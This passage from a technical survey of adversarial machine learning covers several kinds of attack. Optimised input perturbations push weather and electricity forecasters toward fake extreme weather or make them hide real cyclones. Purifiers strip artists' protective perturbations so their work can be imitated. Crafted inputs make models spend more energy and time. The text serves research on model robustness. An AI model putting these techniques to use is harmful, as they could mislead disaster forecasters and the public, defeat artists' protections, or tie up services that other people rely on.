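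The electricity model, a three-layer LSTM, reads a week of hourly consumption and forecasts the next day by sampling. The attack aimed to raise or lower the forecast for the eighteenth hour by half. With a budget of 1.0, it lowered that forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test sequences. If the budget uses the same relative measure as for shares, it allows each of the 168 readings to change by 7.7%. Cutting every reading by 7.7% would lower the forecast by about 7.7%, because the model scales its output by the average of its input. The optimised perturbation therefore had more than twice the effect of this uniform cut. The altered forecasts matched the original for the first few hours before falling below it, so comparing those hours with actual demand would not reveal the attack.

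### Forty denoising steps per forecast step

GenCast, a weather model from Google, forecasts autoregressively, using a diffusion model for each step. At a resolution of one degree, it describes the atmosphere with more than 5 million numbers at 65,160 grid points. Given the two latest states, it uses 40 denoising steps to turn random noise into a forecast of the weather 12 hours later. That result becomes an input for the next 12-hour forecast. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times to get an ensemble.

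In principle, an attacker could fix the noise and differentiate through the whole sampling process. A two-day forecast has four steps, so each gradient would need 160 forward and 160 backward passes through the network, with intermediate results stored or recomputed. An attack of 50 rounds would need 8,000 of each. GenCast's developers avoided the same problem in training by picking one noise level at random and removing all the noise in a single step.

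Earlier attacks on diffusion models, including AdvDM, which protects pictures against imitation, use this shortcut. It is poorly suited to GenCast because the result depends heavily on the noise level drawn. At a low level, the input has little influence because the noisy state already contains most of the answer. At a high level, the input matters much more. The gradients therefore vary widely from one draw to the next.

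Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, use two noise levels for each forecast step:

1. Draw one level from the noisier half of the schedule and one from the quieter half.
2. Start from random noise at the higher level.
3. Denoise to the lower level in one step.
4. Denoise from there to a clean state, which is the approximate weather 12 hours later.
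5. Feed that state back in and repeat with newly drawn levels.

This takes eight passes for a two-day forecast instead of 160. Every round of the attack draws new noise and new noise levels, so the perturbation has to work across many draws. In effect, this is reparametrisation with one sample per round, applied to an approximation of GenCast that takes less compute. The finished perturbation is then tested on GenCast itself.

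### The budget and the results

The attacker in this scenario controls one of the roughly 100 weather satellites that supply data. For each variable $v$, such as temperature, the perturbation must average zero over the globe and have a standard deviation of at most $\epsilon$. A projection enforces both after every round:

$$\Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = (\delta-\mu_v)\cdot\frac{\min(\epsilon,\sigma_v)}{\sigma_v},$$

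where $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the perturbation's current mean and standard deviation. The limit applies to the whole globe, so the attacker can concentrate the change in one region.

Imgrund and colleagues express the budget as an increase in noise of at most 0.25% relative to the background error, the typical gap between a short-range forecast and the state forecasters later settle on. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack and give the original budget as 0.07 in normalised units. The two figures agree if 0.25% is the rise in *total* noise, because $\sqrt{1+0.07^2}\approx 1.0025$. On that reading, the perturbation is about 7% as large as the background error. The abstract of Imgrund and colleagues' 2025 paper describes changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the method limits the size of the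 changes, not their number.

Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 cities at random from the thousand most populous urban centres and paired each with a random date in 2022. They altered the input two days before that date to try to produce extreme wind, heat or rain in the city, and took the median of a five-member ensemble as the forecast. With the full 0.25% budget, the average shifts were 30.7 m/s of wind (111 km/h, averaged over 12 hours), 24.6 °C and 221 mm of rain in 12 hours. Budgets of about 0.08% for wind and temperature and under 0.05% for rain were enough to pass their thresholds for extreme weather. AdvDM reached none of the thresholds within the full budget, and DP-Attacker, a method designed to attack robot controllers, reached only the one for temperature.

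The table shows what share of the full attack's shift remains when parts of the attack are removed, for 200 combinations of target and budget.

| Version of the attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without momentum and shrinking steps | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| With the single noise level used in training | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Without either improvement | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

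The second noise level matters most for all three variables. For rain the better optimiser is nearly as important.

The same method can hide real events. Applied two and a half days before the peak, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. It also erased the eastern part of the 2006 European heat wave, but overshot and forecast 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. A forecaster would probably question temperatures that low, though an attacker could avoid them by aiming for a specific temperature.

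Imgrund and colleagues then asked whether a defender could notice the altered input. They assumed an ideal defender who knows the exact variance of the natural errors and checks whether the input varies too much. At the budget needed for an extreme forecast, this test caught 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks, compared with more than 99.9% of the attacks made with AdvDM.

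Those rates depend on how many false alarms the defender accepts. A test that flags 1% of clean inputs would flag at least 1% of altered ones, so this test must have flagged fewer than 0.2% of clean inputs. If the 5 million errors are independent and 0.08% is again the rise in total noise, a test that flags 1% of clean inputs would catch more than half of the wind and temperature attacks. Real defenders would do worse than this, because they do not know the natural variance exactly and errors at neighbouring points are related. The attack may well go unnoticed in practice, but the 3% figure does not show that even an ideal defender would miss it.

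The attack also changes the gridded state directly, whereas a real attacker who controls a satellite could change only its readings. Weather services merge these readings with other observations and with their previous forecast, which could weaken the perturbation or change its shape. They also issue new forecasts every few hours, so the attacker would have to keep the deception going until people acted on it.

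### Later attacks on weather models

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, which gives the same forecast each time for the same input, so an ordinary gradient is enough. They changed only the temperature near the ground, limiting the change to part of South America in one test, and penalized implausible values and abrupt transitions. They stress that the model withstands random noise but not their perturbations, whose overall size was 0.565 times that of the noise when they changed temperature everywhere and 0.105 times when they changed only the South American patch.

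The comparison favours the attack because the noise was spread over all 20 of the model's variables. Per altered value, the optimised changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the worldwide test and about twice as large in the patch test. The evidence that FourCastNet withstands noise is also weak, because it comes from averaging many noisy forecasts, and their individual errors can cancel. In the patch test, the attack changed the regional forecast but did not match the target, which Arif and colleagues attribute to the model mixing information between regions.

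People often act on a product derived from the forecast, such as a cyclone's predicted track. TempestExtremes, a program that finds cyclones in a forecast, applies fixed rules such as a minimum wind speed, so it has no useful gradient. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, train a neural network to imitate the program and then attack the network. Cyclones occupy fewer than one in 10,000 grid points, so a network could score well by never predicting one. Deng and colleagues avoid this by training on blurred labels, which spread each cyclone's centre into the surrounding points.

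Their main attack changes GraphCast's finished forecast, which is easier than changing the observations. They then use the altered forecast to guide the search for an altered input. An attacker's motive can be money. They mention that French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather.

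### Is the model wrong, or is the weather chaotic?

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its state can grow into large ones. If a small change to a model's input makes it forecast a hurricane, the forecast may therefore be correct for the altered state. Michel and colleagues raised a similar objection to attacks on translation models, where a changed translation is not an error if the attack also changed the meaning of the source sentence.

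The attacker's forecast is wrong in either case, since the real atmosphere was never in the altered state, but the remedy depends on how the atmosphere would have responded to that state. If it would have responded as the model predicted, better data security is the only defence. If not, the model has a flaw that better training might fix.

Showing that the model withstands random noise doesn't settle the question, because a physical model might behave the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic for image classifiers applies to any forecasting system with many inputs, including one built on the laws of physics. GenCast has 5 million input values, so an optimised perturbation 7% as large as random noise can move the input $0.07\times\sqrt{5{,}000{,}000}\approx 157$ times as far in the direction to which the forecast is most sensitive.

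Researchers have steered physical models with optimised perturbations. *Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization* (2019) strengthened simulated cyclones using the adjoint of a standard physical model, which computes the same kind of backward sensitivity as backpropagation. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) uses a physical model to calculate which small interventions might change real weather. A damaging perturbation is therefore not evidence that a model is flawed.

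Neural weather models also get some of these sensitivities right. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes one whose sensitivity maps closely resemble those of a physical model, though they are smoother. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) finds that fast-growing perturbations of Pangu-Weather, another neural model, have patterns that make meteorological sense. But accurate forecasts do not guarantee realistic sensitivities, and *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) recommends testing a model's gradients separately.

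Other evidence suggests that tiny changes to the starting state grow too slowly in neural models. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the growth of tiny random changes in physical and neural models. In the physical models, the smallest changes grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The neural models are still chaotic, but the smallest changes grew slowly in them, at a rate that did not depend on their size.

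Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. But the one-hour version amplified small errors much more like a physical model does. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread among GenCast's forecasts grew realistically at large scales. That spread came from the model's random sampling, though, so it is little evidence of how GenCast responds to a changed input.

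If a model underreacts to random changes but forecasts a hurricane after a small optimised one, learned chaos is a less convincing explanation. It could still be correct, because the atmosphere may be truly unstable in the optimised direction.

Ueyama and colleagues tested more directly whether the attack on GenCast makes physical sense. They used it to suppress rain in 219 extreme events, changing only temperature and wind one 12-hour step ahead. On average, it removed 95% of the rain in the target regions. In the examples they plotted, the rain almost vanished, and in India and Mozambique none of it appeared in neighbouring areas. The largest changes were high in the atmosphere, although this kind of rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. During the later denoising steps, GenCast's internal state also moved sharply away from the states it reaches on real weather data.

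These signs point to a flaw in the model, but Ueyama and colleagues were promoting their own gentler method and chose tests on which it does well. In their transfer test, the perturbations made for GenCast also reduced rain in GraphCast's forecasts for India and Brazil, but not enough in Japan. Even successful transfer would be weak evidence of realism, because both models learned from the same historical record and may share its errors.

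Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, measure how much of such an effect is specific to one model. They adjust the starting state to improve the forecast, the reverse of an attack. States optimised for GraphCast cut its ten-day error by 86% on average over 732 forecasts. When Pangu-Weather started from the same states, its error fell by at most 21%. Most of the improvement therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's quirks, and an attacker who follows the same gradients in the opposite direction presumably exploits many of them.

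Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and used small adjustments to GraphCast's weights to account for the rest. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. An attacker could likewise keep only the changes that affect several models similarly.

A stronger test would be to run the attacked state through a physical model, which none of these studies did. Ueyama and colleagues explain that physical models need a starting state in which winds, temperatures and pressures balance, and that a perturbation without this balance may quickly die away. This makes the experiment awkward, but a change that fades in a physical model and produces a hurricane in GenCast would be strong evidence of a fault in GenCast.

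## Perturbing images against diffusion models

People use diffusion models to edit photographs and imitate artists, and the person who perturbs an image is often its owner. Someone who posts a portrait may not want strangers to edit it into a compromising scene, and an illustrator may not want a model to copy their work. They add a small perturbation before publishing, hoping that the picture will look normal to people but make a diffusion model fail. The person who builds the adversarial example is therefore the defender here, instead of the attacker as usual. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, call the person who tries to imitate a protected artist the forger.

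To edit a picture, the forger's model adds noise to it up to a chosen level and then removes the noise, guided by a text prompt. The result keeps the rough layout but has new content. An inpainting model does this only inside a masked region. To copy a style, the forger fine-tunes a model, or trains it a little further, on a few of the artist's pictures. The most popular tools against style copying are Mist and Glaze. Glaze's developers released it as a free application in March 2023.

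### Two routes into a latent diffusion model

Most of these protections target Stable Diffusion, a public family of latent diffusion models whose denoiser works on latent codes between an encoder and a decoder.

PhotoGuard (2023) attacks the encoder. It pulls the picture's code towards a chosen target, such as the code of a plain grey image:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta)-z_{\mathrm{target}}\big\|_2^2.$$

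PhotoGuard's simpler version is the latent attack that Kos and colleagues used on VAEs. If it succeeds, the denoiser starts from something close to a grey image and has little of the original to edit. A stronger version optimizes the perturbation through the whole editing process, but it takes a lot of computation and the image's owner has to know which editing process the forger will use.

AdvDM (2023) aims at the denoiser. It takes the loss on which the model was trained and maximises it:

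$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\big\|\eta_\theta(z_t,t)-\eta\big\|_2^2,\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta.$$

At each PGD step the owner draws a noise level $t$ and noise $\eta$ and changes the picture to make the denoiser predict the noise badly. Mist combines the two losses.

Fine-tuning adds a complication, because the forger will train the weights $\theta$ on the perturbed picture. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, write the owner's ideal as

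$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(x+\delta;\theta),$$

a picture from which the model learns badly however long it trains. In practice, owners usually settle for maximising the loss of a model they already have.

The chain rule shows why it is hard to say which part of the model AdvDM exploits. Its gradient with respect to the picture is, for one draw of $t$ and $\eta$,

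$$2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;J_{\mathrm{enc}}^{T}\,J_{\eta_\theta}^{T}\,\big(\eta_\theta(z_t,t)-\eta\big),$$

where $J_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $J_{\eta_\theta}$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and the denoiser. The owner can change only pixels, so even an attack aimed at the denoiser has to pass through the encoder.

### Evidence that the encoder is the weak part

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, measured how far protections move the latent code. On normalised scales, the code could change ten times as much as the pixels under AdvDM as well as PhotoGuard and Mist. When they decoded the protected codes directly, without the denoiser, the results had the same blurs, colours and target patterns as the edited pictures.

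They then left out the encoder and ran PGD directly on the latent code. The denoiser still predicted the noise sensibly with a budget of 0.5 in normalised units, nearly ten times the pixel budget. This is the most direct test of the denoiser, but a failed gradient attack proves little if the gradients are poor. Xue and colleagues describe the denoiser's gradients as weak and unstable, so gradient masking could explain part of the result.

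They found stronger evidence by deleting the denoiser's derivatives, $J_{\eta_\theta}$, from AdvDM's gradient and passing the prediction error straight to the encoder. The attack ran twice as fast, used half the memory and protected pictures just as well, so the derivatives had contributed little to the protection. Minimising AdvDM's loss also protected pictures, by blurring the edits. That would be strange if the protection depended on making the denoiser's predictions worse.

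If the encoder causes the vulnerability, diffusion models that work directly on pixels should resist the attack. Xue and Chen (2024) tested this in *Pixel is a Barrier* by running the same kind of attack on both types of model. They scored the models' edits with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Higher values mean worse edits.

| Model | Works on | FID, clean pictures | FID, budget 4/255 | FID, budget 16/255 |
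|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent codes | 44 | 114 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent codes | 45 | 113 | 226 |
| DiT-256 | latent codes | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

The type of denoiser does not explain the difference, since DiT-256 and the two Stable Diffusion models are all vulnerable. DiT-256 uses a transformer, while the Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again. DeepFloyd's first stage scored badly even on clean pictures, which left less room for the attack to worsen its score, but a separate similarity measure also hardly changed.

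Xue and Chen suggest that pixel-space denoisers resist adversarial perturbations because they train on images with Gaussian noise. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier remained almost as vulnerable after training with noise as large as the adversarial perturbation. Diffusion models also train on noise far larger than the perturbation, which may explain their resistance.

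### Evidence for the denoiser

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its experiments attack one module of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a time by pushing the module's output as far as possible from its value on the clean picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f^m(x,p)-f^m(x+\delta,p)\big\|_2,$$

where $f^m$ is the output of module $m$ and $p$ is the text prompt. The budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, with 15 PGD steps. The CLIP score below measures how well the edited picture matches the prompt, and SSIM measures how closely it resembles the edit of the clean picture. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

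| Target of the attack | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean picture) | 34.74 | 1.000 |
| None (random noise) | 34.18 | 0.198 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.48 | 0.250 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.37 | 0.108 |
| Denoiser: feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 0.096 |
| Denoiser: residual blocks | 29.89 | 0.076 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 0.223 |

The residual blocks, convolutional layers that add their output to their input, appear to be the weakest part by a wide margin. But every perturbation in this experiment starts in the pixels and passes through the encoder, so the table compares attack objectives. Unlike the latent-space test of Xue and colleagues, it does not isolate the denoiser.

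The encoder attack was also suspiciously weak, doing about as much damage as random noise. In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) found PhotoGuard's encoder loss highly damaging at a smaller budget of 16/255, with an FID of 202 against 256 for AdvDM. Pushing a code away from its starting point for 15 steps is probably a poor way to attack an encoder. The other attacks also seem to have fallen short of the worst case, since perturbations built on the residual blocks of version 1.5 disrupted version 1.4 more than those built on 1.4 itself (29.7 against 30.9). For inpainting, where the model keeps the main object, the encoder attack lowered the CLIP score more than any other attack.

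Work by Yang and colleagues from 2025 supports both sides. They perturbed latent codes directly and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. The model's images looked almost the same as the decoded perturbed codes, so the model had learned from the codes normally. In a pixel-space U-Net, they found that a perturbation's effect grew in the middle of the network's second half and shrank again before the output, so disturbing an internal layer does not guarantee a disturbed image.

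Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, target the U-Net's middle block, which encodes high-level content. They alternate between training that block on the perturbed picture, which imitates a forger's fine-tuning, and changing the picture to raise the loss. A variant trains only the block's cross-attention weights, about 0.05% as many parameters, and they report that it gave the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) also targets the U-Net's internal features, and *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) targets its attention and noise prediction.

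These results are compatible with a fragile encoder, which lets a small change in pixels become a large change in the code. The owner can use the denoiser to find which of these large changes do the most harm. A successful attack on latent codes or on a pixel-space model would be the best evidence that the denoiser is weak by itself, but neither group that tried succeeded.

### Transfer between model versions

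Image owners do not know which model a forger will use, so protective perturbations have to transfer between models. They often do between versions of Stable Diffusion. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, residual-block perturbations built on version 1.5 cut the CLIP score of version 2.1 from 32.0 to 28.5, but perturbations built on version 2.1 cut the score of version 1.5 only from 34.7 to 33.9. The paper concludes that newer versions inherit the defects of older ones and add their own, but one newer version is weak evidence for that.

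Encoder perturbations built on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 gave scores within 0.05 of one another on every model tested. This suggests that some of the transfer occurs simply because the versions have practically the same encoder. If so, the owner has not really attacked a different model.

Protection weakens as the target model differs more from the one used to make the perturbations. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* reports that perturbations made on InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, were no better than random noise against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports that all the methods tested worked less well when perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were used against Stable Diffusion 3. The paper attributes this to the newer model's transformer denoiser,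 but Stable Diffusion 3 also has a new autoencoder.

### Whether forgers can remove the protection

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a protection against the fine-tuning method DreamBooth. For each of five historical and five contemporary artists, they protected 18 pictures and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on those pictures. For ten prompts per artist, five paid annotators compared the picture this model generated with one from a model fine-tuned on unprotected art. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the model fine-tuned on protected art, so 50% means the protection made no difference and a rate near 0% means it worked.

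The forger tried four simple treatments:

- adding Gaussian noise to the pictures;
- adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model, a method known as DiffPure;
- "noisy upscaling", which adds noise and then applies a model for enlarging pictures;
- a more complex method that optimises the picture using the model's weights.

Noisy upscaling worked best, with a median success rate above 40% for each tool. Glaze's developers had tested an upscaler after JPEG compression and found their protection robust. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler had been trained on images with Gaussian noise, so it removes such noise well but magnifies JPEG artefacts. Replacing the compression with Gaussian noise defeated the protection.

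Glaze also worked poorly when the forger did nothing to evade it. The forger's success rate was 30%, compared with the at most 10% implied by the original evaluation. The main difference was that the forger used an ordinary fine-tuning script with a different software library and settings, and artists cannot control that choice.

A rate of 40% means that protected art still gave slightly worse copies than unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues close the gap by letting the forger choose the best of the four treatments for each picture, which matches or beats the unprotected baseline. But they use the same annotators' votes to choose the best treatment and to score it. If each treatment won 40% of independent votes, choosing the best of four this way would score about 62% by chance. A real forger can choose by eye, but the figure for a single treatment is the fairest summary. The annotators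 were not artists, because most of the artists approached did not want to take part in a study exposing the tools' limits.

The dispute over the encoder bears on which model a forger should use to clean a protected picture. Xue and Chen add a little noise to the picture and denoise it with DeepFloyd IF, which works on pixels. With AdvDM protection at 16/255, the edits had an FID of 297 before this treatment and 161 after it, compared with 166 for edits of pictures that were never protected. The FID was 300 after cleaning with a latent diffusion model and 296 after JPEG compression.

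### A test with a different model on 2,100 edits

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, ran a larger test. They built six protections on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and applied them to pictures of celebrities, objects and animals for 2,100 editing tasks. Their purifier, EditorClean, adapts FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. They trained it for about four hours on some 2,000 public pictures to redraw noisy pictures without the noise. The training data included no protected pictures, and EditorClean cleans one in about a minute.

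The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, between edits of the treated picture and edits of the clean original. Higher values mean the forger gets closer to the edit they wanted.

| Protection | No treatment | JPEG compression | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| Score distillation (Xue and colleagues) | 16.0 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
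| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| None (clean picture) | identical | 22.2 | 19.6 |

The last row is the baseline. EditorClean redraws the picture, which changes later edits even when there is no protection to remove, and this limits the score to about 19.6 dB. Three protections score within half a decibel of that limit. PhotoGuard and Mist keep some effect, but they are also among the most visible, and adding more noise before cleaning raised both to 18.3 dB. At half the budget, 8/255, all six protections scored between 19.4 and 19.7 dB after cleaning, so they had no measurable effect left.

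JPEG compression and EditorClean also restored style copying. An automatic classifier recognised the intended style in only 0.7% of pictures generated from art protected with Mist at 8/255. That share rose to 90.3% after JPEG compression and 99.3% after EditorClean, compared with 99.7% for unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues consider automatic scores unreliable for style, but a change this large is hard to dismiss.

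Zhao and colleagues conclude that protections work only on the model they were built for, but their results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 don't fit this. Without any cleaning, the signal-to-noise ratio on 2.0 was within 0.6 decibels of its value on version 1.5, and four of the six protections did slightly more damage on 2.0 by that measure. The claim fits newer systems better. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and three other editors edited uncleaned protected pictures about as well as unprotected ones, although the evidence is a few example pictures and not scores.

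They also adapted three protections to Step1X-Edit, a transformer-based editor. These did damage its edits, but EditorClean, also a transformer, removed most of the damage. The forger needs a model that the perturbation does not fool, and that model can belong to the same broad family as the editor.

Failed transfer has different consequences for protected pictures than for classifiers. An adversarial example that does not fool a second classifier can still fool the first. But if a protected picture does not disrupt a second diffusion model, that model can redraw it without the perturbation, and the first model can then edit the redrawn picture. One resistant model is therefore enough to undo the protection against all of them.

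Forgers have other ways to defeat image protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) does so with ordinary image-to-image models and a text prompt. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, which estimates the perturbation added by Glaze or the related tool Nightshade and subtracts it from the picture.

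### Why the owner moves first

Purification has a troubled history as a defence for classifiers, because an attacker who knows the purifier can build a perturbation that survives it. The owner of a picture has no such opportunity. The perturbation is fixed at publication, and the forger chooses the purifier and the editor afterwards. Let $D(\delta,P)$ be the damage that perturbation $\delta$ does to the forger's result after purifier $P$. For any such function,

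$$\max_\delta\,\min_P\,D(\delta,P)\;\le\;\min_P\,\max_\delta\,D(\delta,P).$$

The left side is the result an owner can guarantee by choosing first, and the right side is the result an attacker on a classifier can guarantee by choosing second. For example, if there are two perturbations and two purifiers, and each purifier removes only one perturbation, a different one in each case, then whoever chooses second can always win.

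New purifiers also keep appearing after a picture is published. Hönig and colleagues found that new versions of Glaze and Mist, released after their user study, still failed. Glaze 2.1 then targeted their specific methods, but it cannot protect pictures that artists had already published, because replacing a picture on a website does not remove copies from archives or from the forger's disk. *Glaze* (2023) lists the difficulty of staying future-proof as a limitation, along with the older, unprotected art that forgers can still use.

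Protection may still stop a forger who uses an old model and makes no effort to get around it. Against other forgers, it can leave an artist worse off, because it lowers the quality of the published work and may persuade the artist to publish pictures they would otherwise have kept back.

### Protections built to withstand purification

Some newer methods deal with parts of the owner's uncertainty. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the owner's not knowing the forger's instructions. They average one-step predictions from several nearby noisy states, which avoids differentiating through the whole editing process, and push that average away from the clean edit. They report better protection than earlier methods on two editors, including for instructions not used in building the perturbation. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) concerns resizing, a more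 ordinary threat. In the 2023 experiments on Stable Diffusion's modules, randomly resizing and padding the picture raised the CLIP score under the residual-block attack from 29.9 to 33.8, close to the 34.7 for clean pictures.

Kim and colleagues address the use of purifiers to remove protective perturbations. They observe that these perturbations have too much energy in fine detail. In natural pictures, energy falls steeply as the detail gets finer, so a purifier can recognise the excess and remove it. Their method, BlurGuard, divides the picture into regions, blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each, and penalises any departure from the original picture's spectrum. It then minimises PhotoGuard's encoder loss.

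They tested each protected picture against seven purifiers, including noisy upscaling and the pixel-space method of Xue and Chen, and kept the result most favourable to the forger. A higher FID here means better protection.

| Protection | FID after the best purifier | FID before purification | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 108 | 116 | 93% |
| AdvDM | 98 | 256 | 38% |
| PhotoGuard | 92 | 202 | 46% |
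| Score distillation | 91 | 189 | 48% |
| Mist | 91 | 234 | 39% |

BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect after purification, largely because its initial effect is much smaller. It then leads AdvDM by about ten points of FID, but the benchmark has only 80 pictures, too few for FID to be reliable. The advantage was clearer for inpainting (163 against 134 for the next best) and when Kim and colleagues added the blurring to Mist (138 against 91). BlurGuard's perturbations are also less visible than the others by most measures, so it is probably a real improvement.

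Testing BlurGuard against the best of seven purifiers is stricter than most earlier tests, but none of the seven was designed to remove it. A forger could train a purifier on pictures protected with BlurGuard, as LightShed does for Glaze, or use a newer model such as the one behind EditorClean. Zhao and colleagues did not include BlurGuard among their six protections, so they did not test whether it resists that kind of cleaning.

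Yang and colleagues take the opposite approach and make the purifier damage the picture. They decided against a perturbation that would survive cleaning because the purifier's random variation was much larger than the perturbation. Their method, AntiPure, raises the purifier's denoising loss, pushes its prediction towards fine grid-like patterns and makes it respond similarly at different noise levels, so that it removes noise badly. The forger then fine-tunes on a picture with visible flaws.

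The method assumes white-box access to the purifier, which an owner who publishes first will rarely have. The results also depend on how much the forger purifies. This table gives the FID of faces generated after purification and fine-tuning. Higher values again mean better protection, and unprotected pictures have an FID of 37.4.

| Purification steps | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
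| 10 | 124.6 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| 30 | 81.2 | 68.8 |
| 40 | 77.3 | 78.2 |

AntiPure's protection gets stronger as the forger runs more purification steps, but it overtakes Anti-DreamBooth on this measure only at 40 steps. Yang and colleagues ran their main comparison at 40 steps, where they judged that purification had converged. A forger has no reason to continue that long, because stopping after 10 steps gives better faces against AntiPure. A forger who doesn't know which protection the picture carries can try several settings and keep the result that looks best.

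## Inputs that make a model run longer

Attackers can swap words to spoil a translation, but they can also try to increase the computation a model uses, regardless of what it outputs. The extra computation can drain a phone's battery, delay a decision that a robot needs immediately, or keep a shared server busy while other users wait.

An attacker can do little to make an ordinary image classifier run longer, because every picture passes through the same layers once and takes nearly the same amount of computation. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) exploited the small variation that remains. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and many units in a network output exactly zero for a typical picture. The attack looks for pictures that produce as few zeros as possible. On a simulated chip of this kind, processing those pictures took only 1% to 3%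 more energy than processing ordinary ones. On real graphics processors, the difference was too small to measure reliably.

Classifiers with early exits are more exposed. They have extra outputs partway through the network and stop at the first one that is confident enough. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, made such networks 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical deployment on small connected devices. An attacker can at most force the input through every layer of these classifiers, whereas an autoregressive model has no such natural limit.

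### The cost of one more word

An autoregressive captioning model encodes the picture once, then runs its decoder once for every token. It stops when it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit that the operator has set. For a caption of $N$ tokens, the running time is roughly

$$T(N) = T_0 + N c,$$

where $T_0$ is the fixed cost of reading the picture and $c$ is the cost per token.

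*Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that BLIP, a small captioning model, took 0.21 seconds for captions averaging 10 tokens and 5.13 seconds for captions averaging 319. These measurements give realistic values of about 0.016 seconds for $c$ and 0.05 seconds for $T_0$. If an attacker stretches a caption from 10 tokens to 500, the time rises from 0.21 seconds to about 8, so one altered picture occupies the processor for as long as 38 ordinary ones.

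Energy use is approximately linear in the number of output tokens. A transformer uses all the earlier tokens to compute each new one, so later tokens can take more energy. BLIP used 0.95 joules per token on the short captions and 1.28 on the long ones.

### Postponing the end

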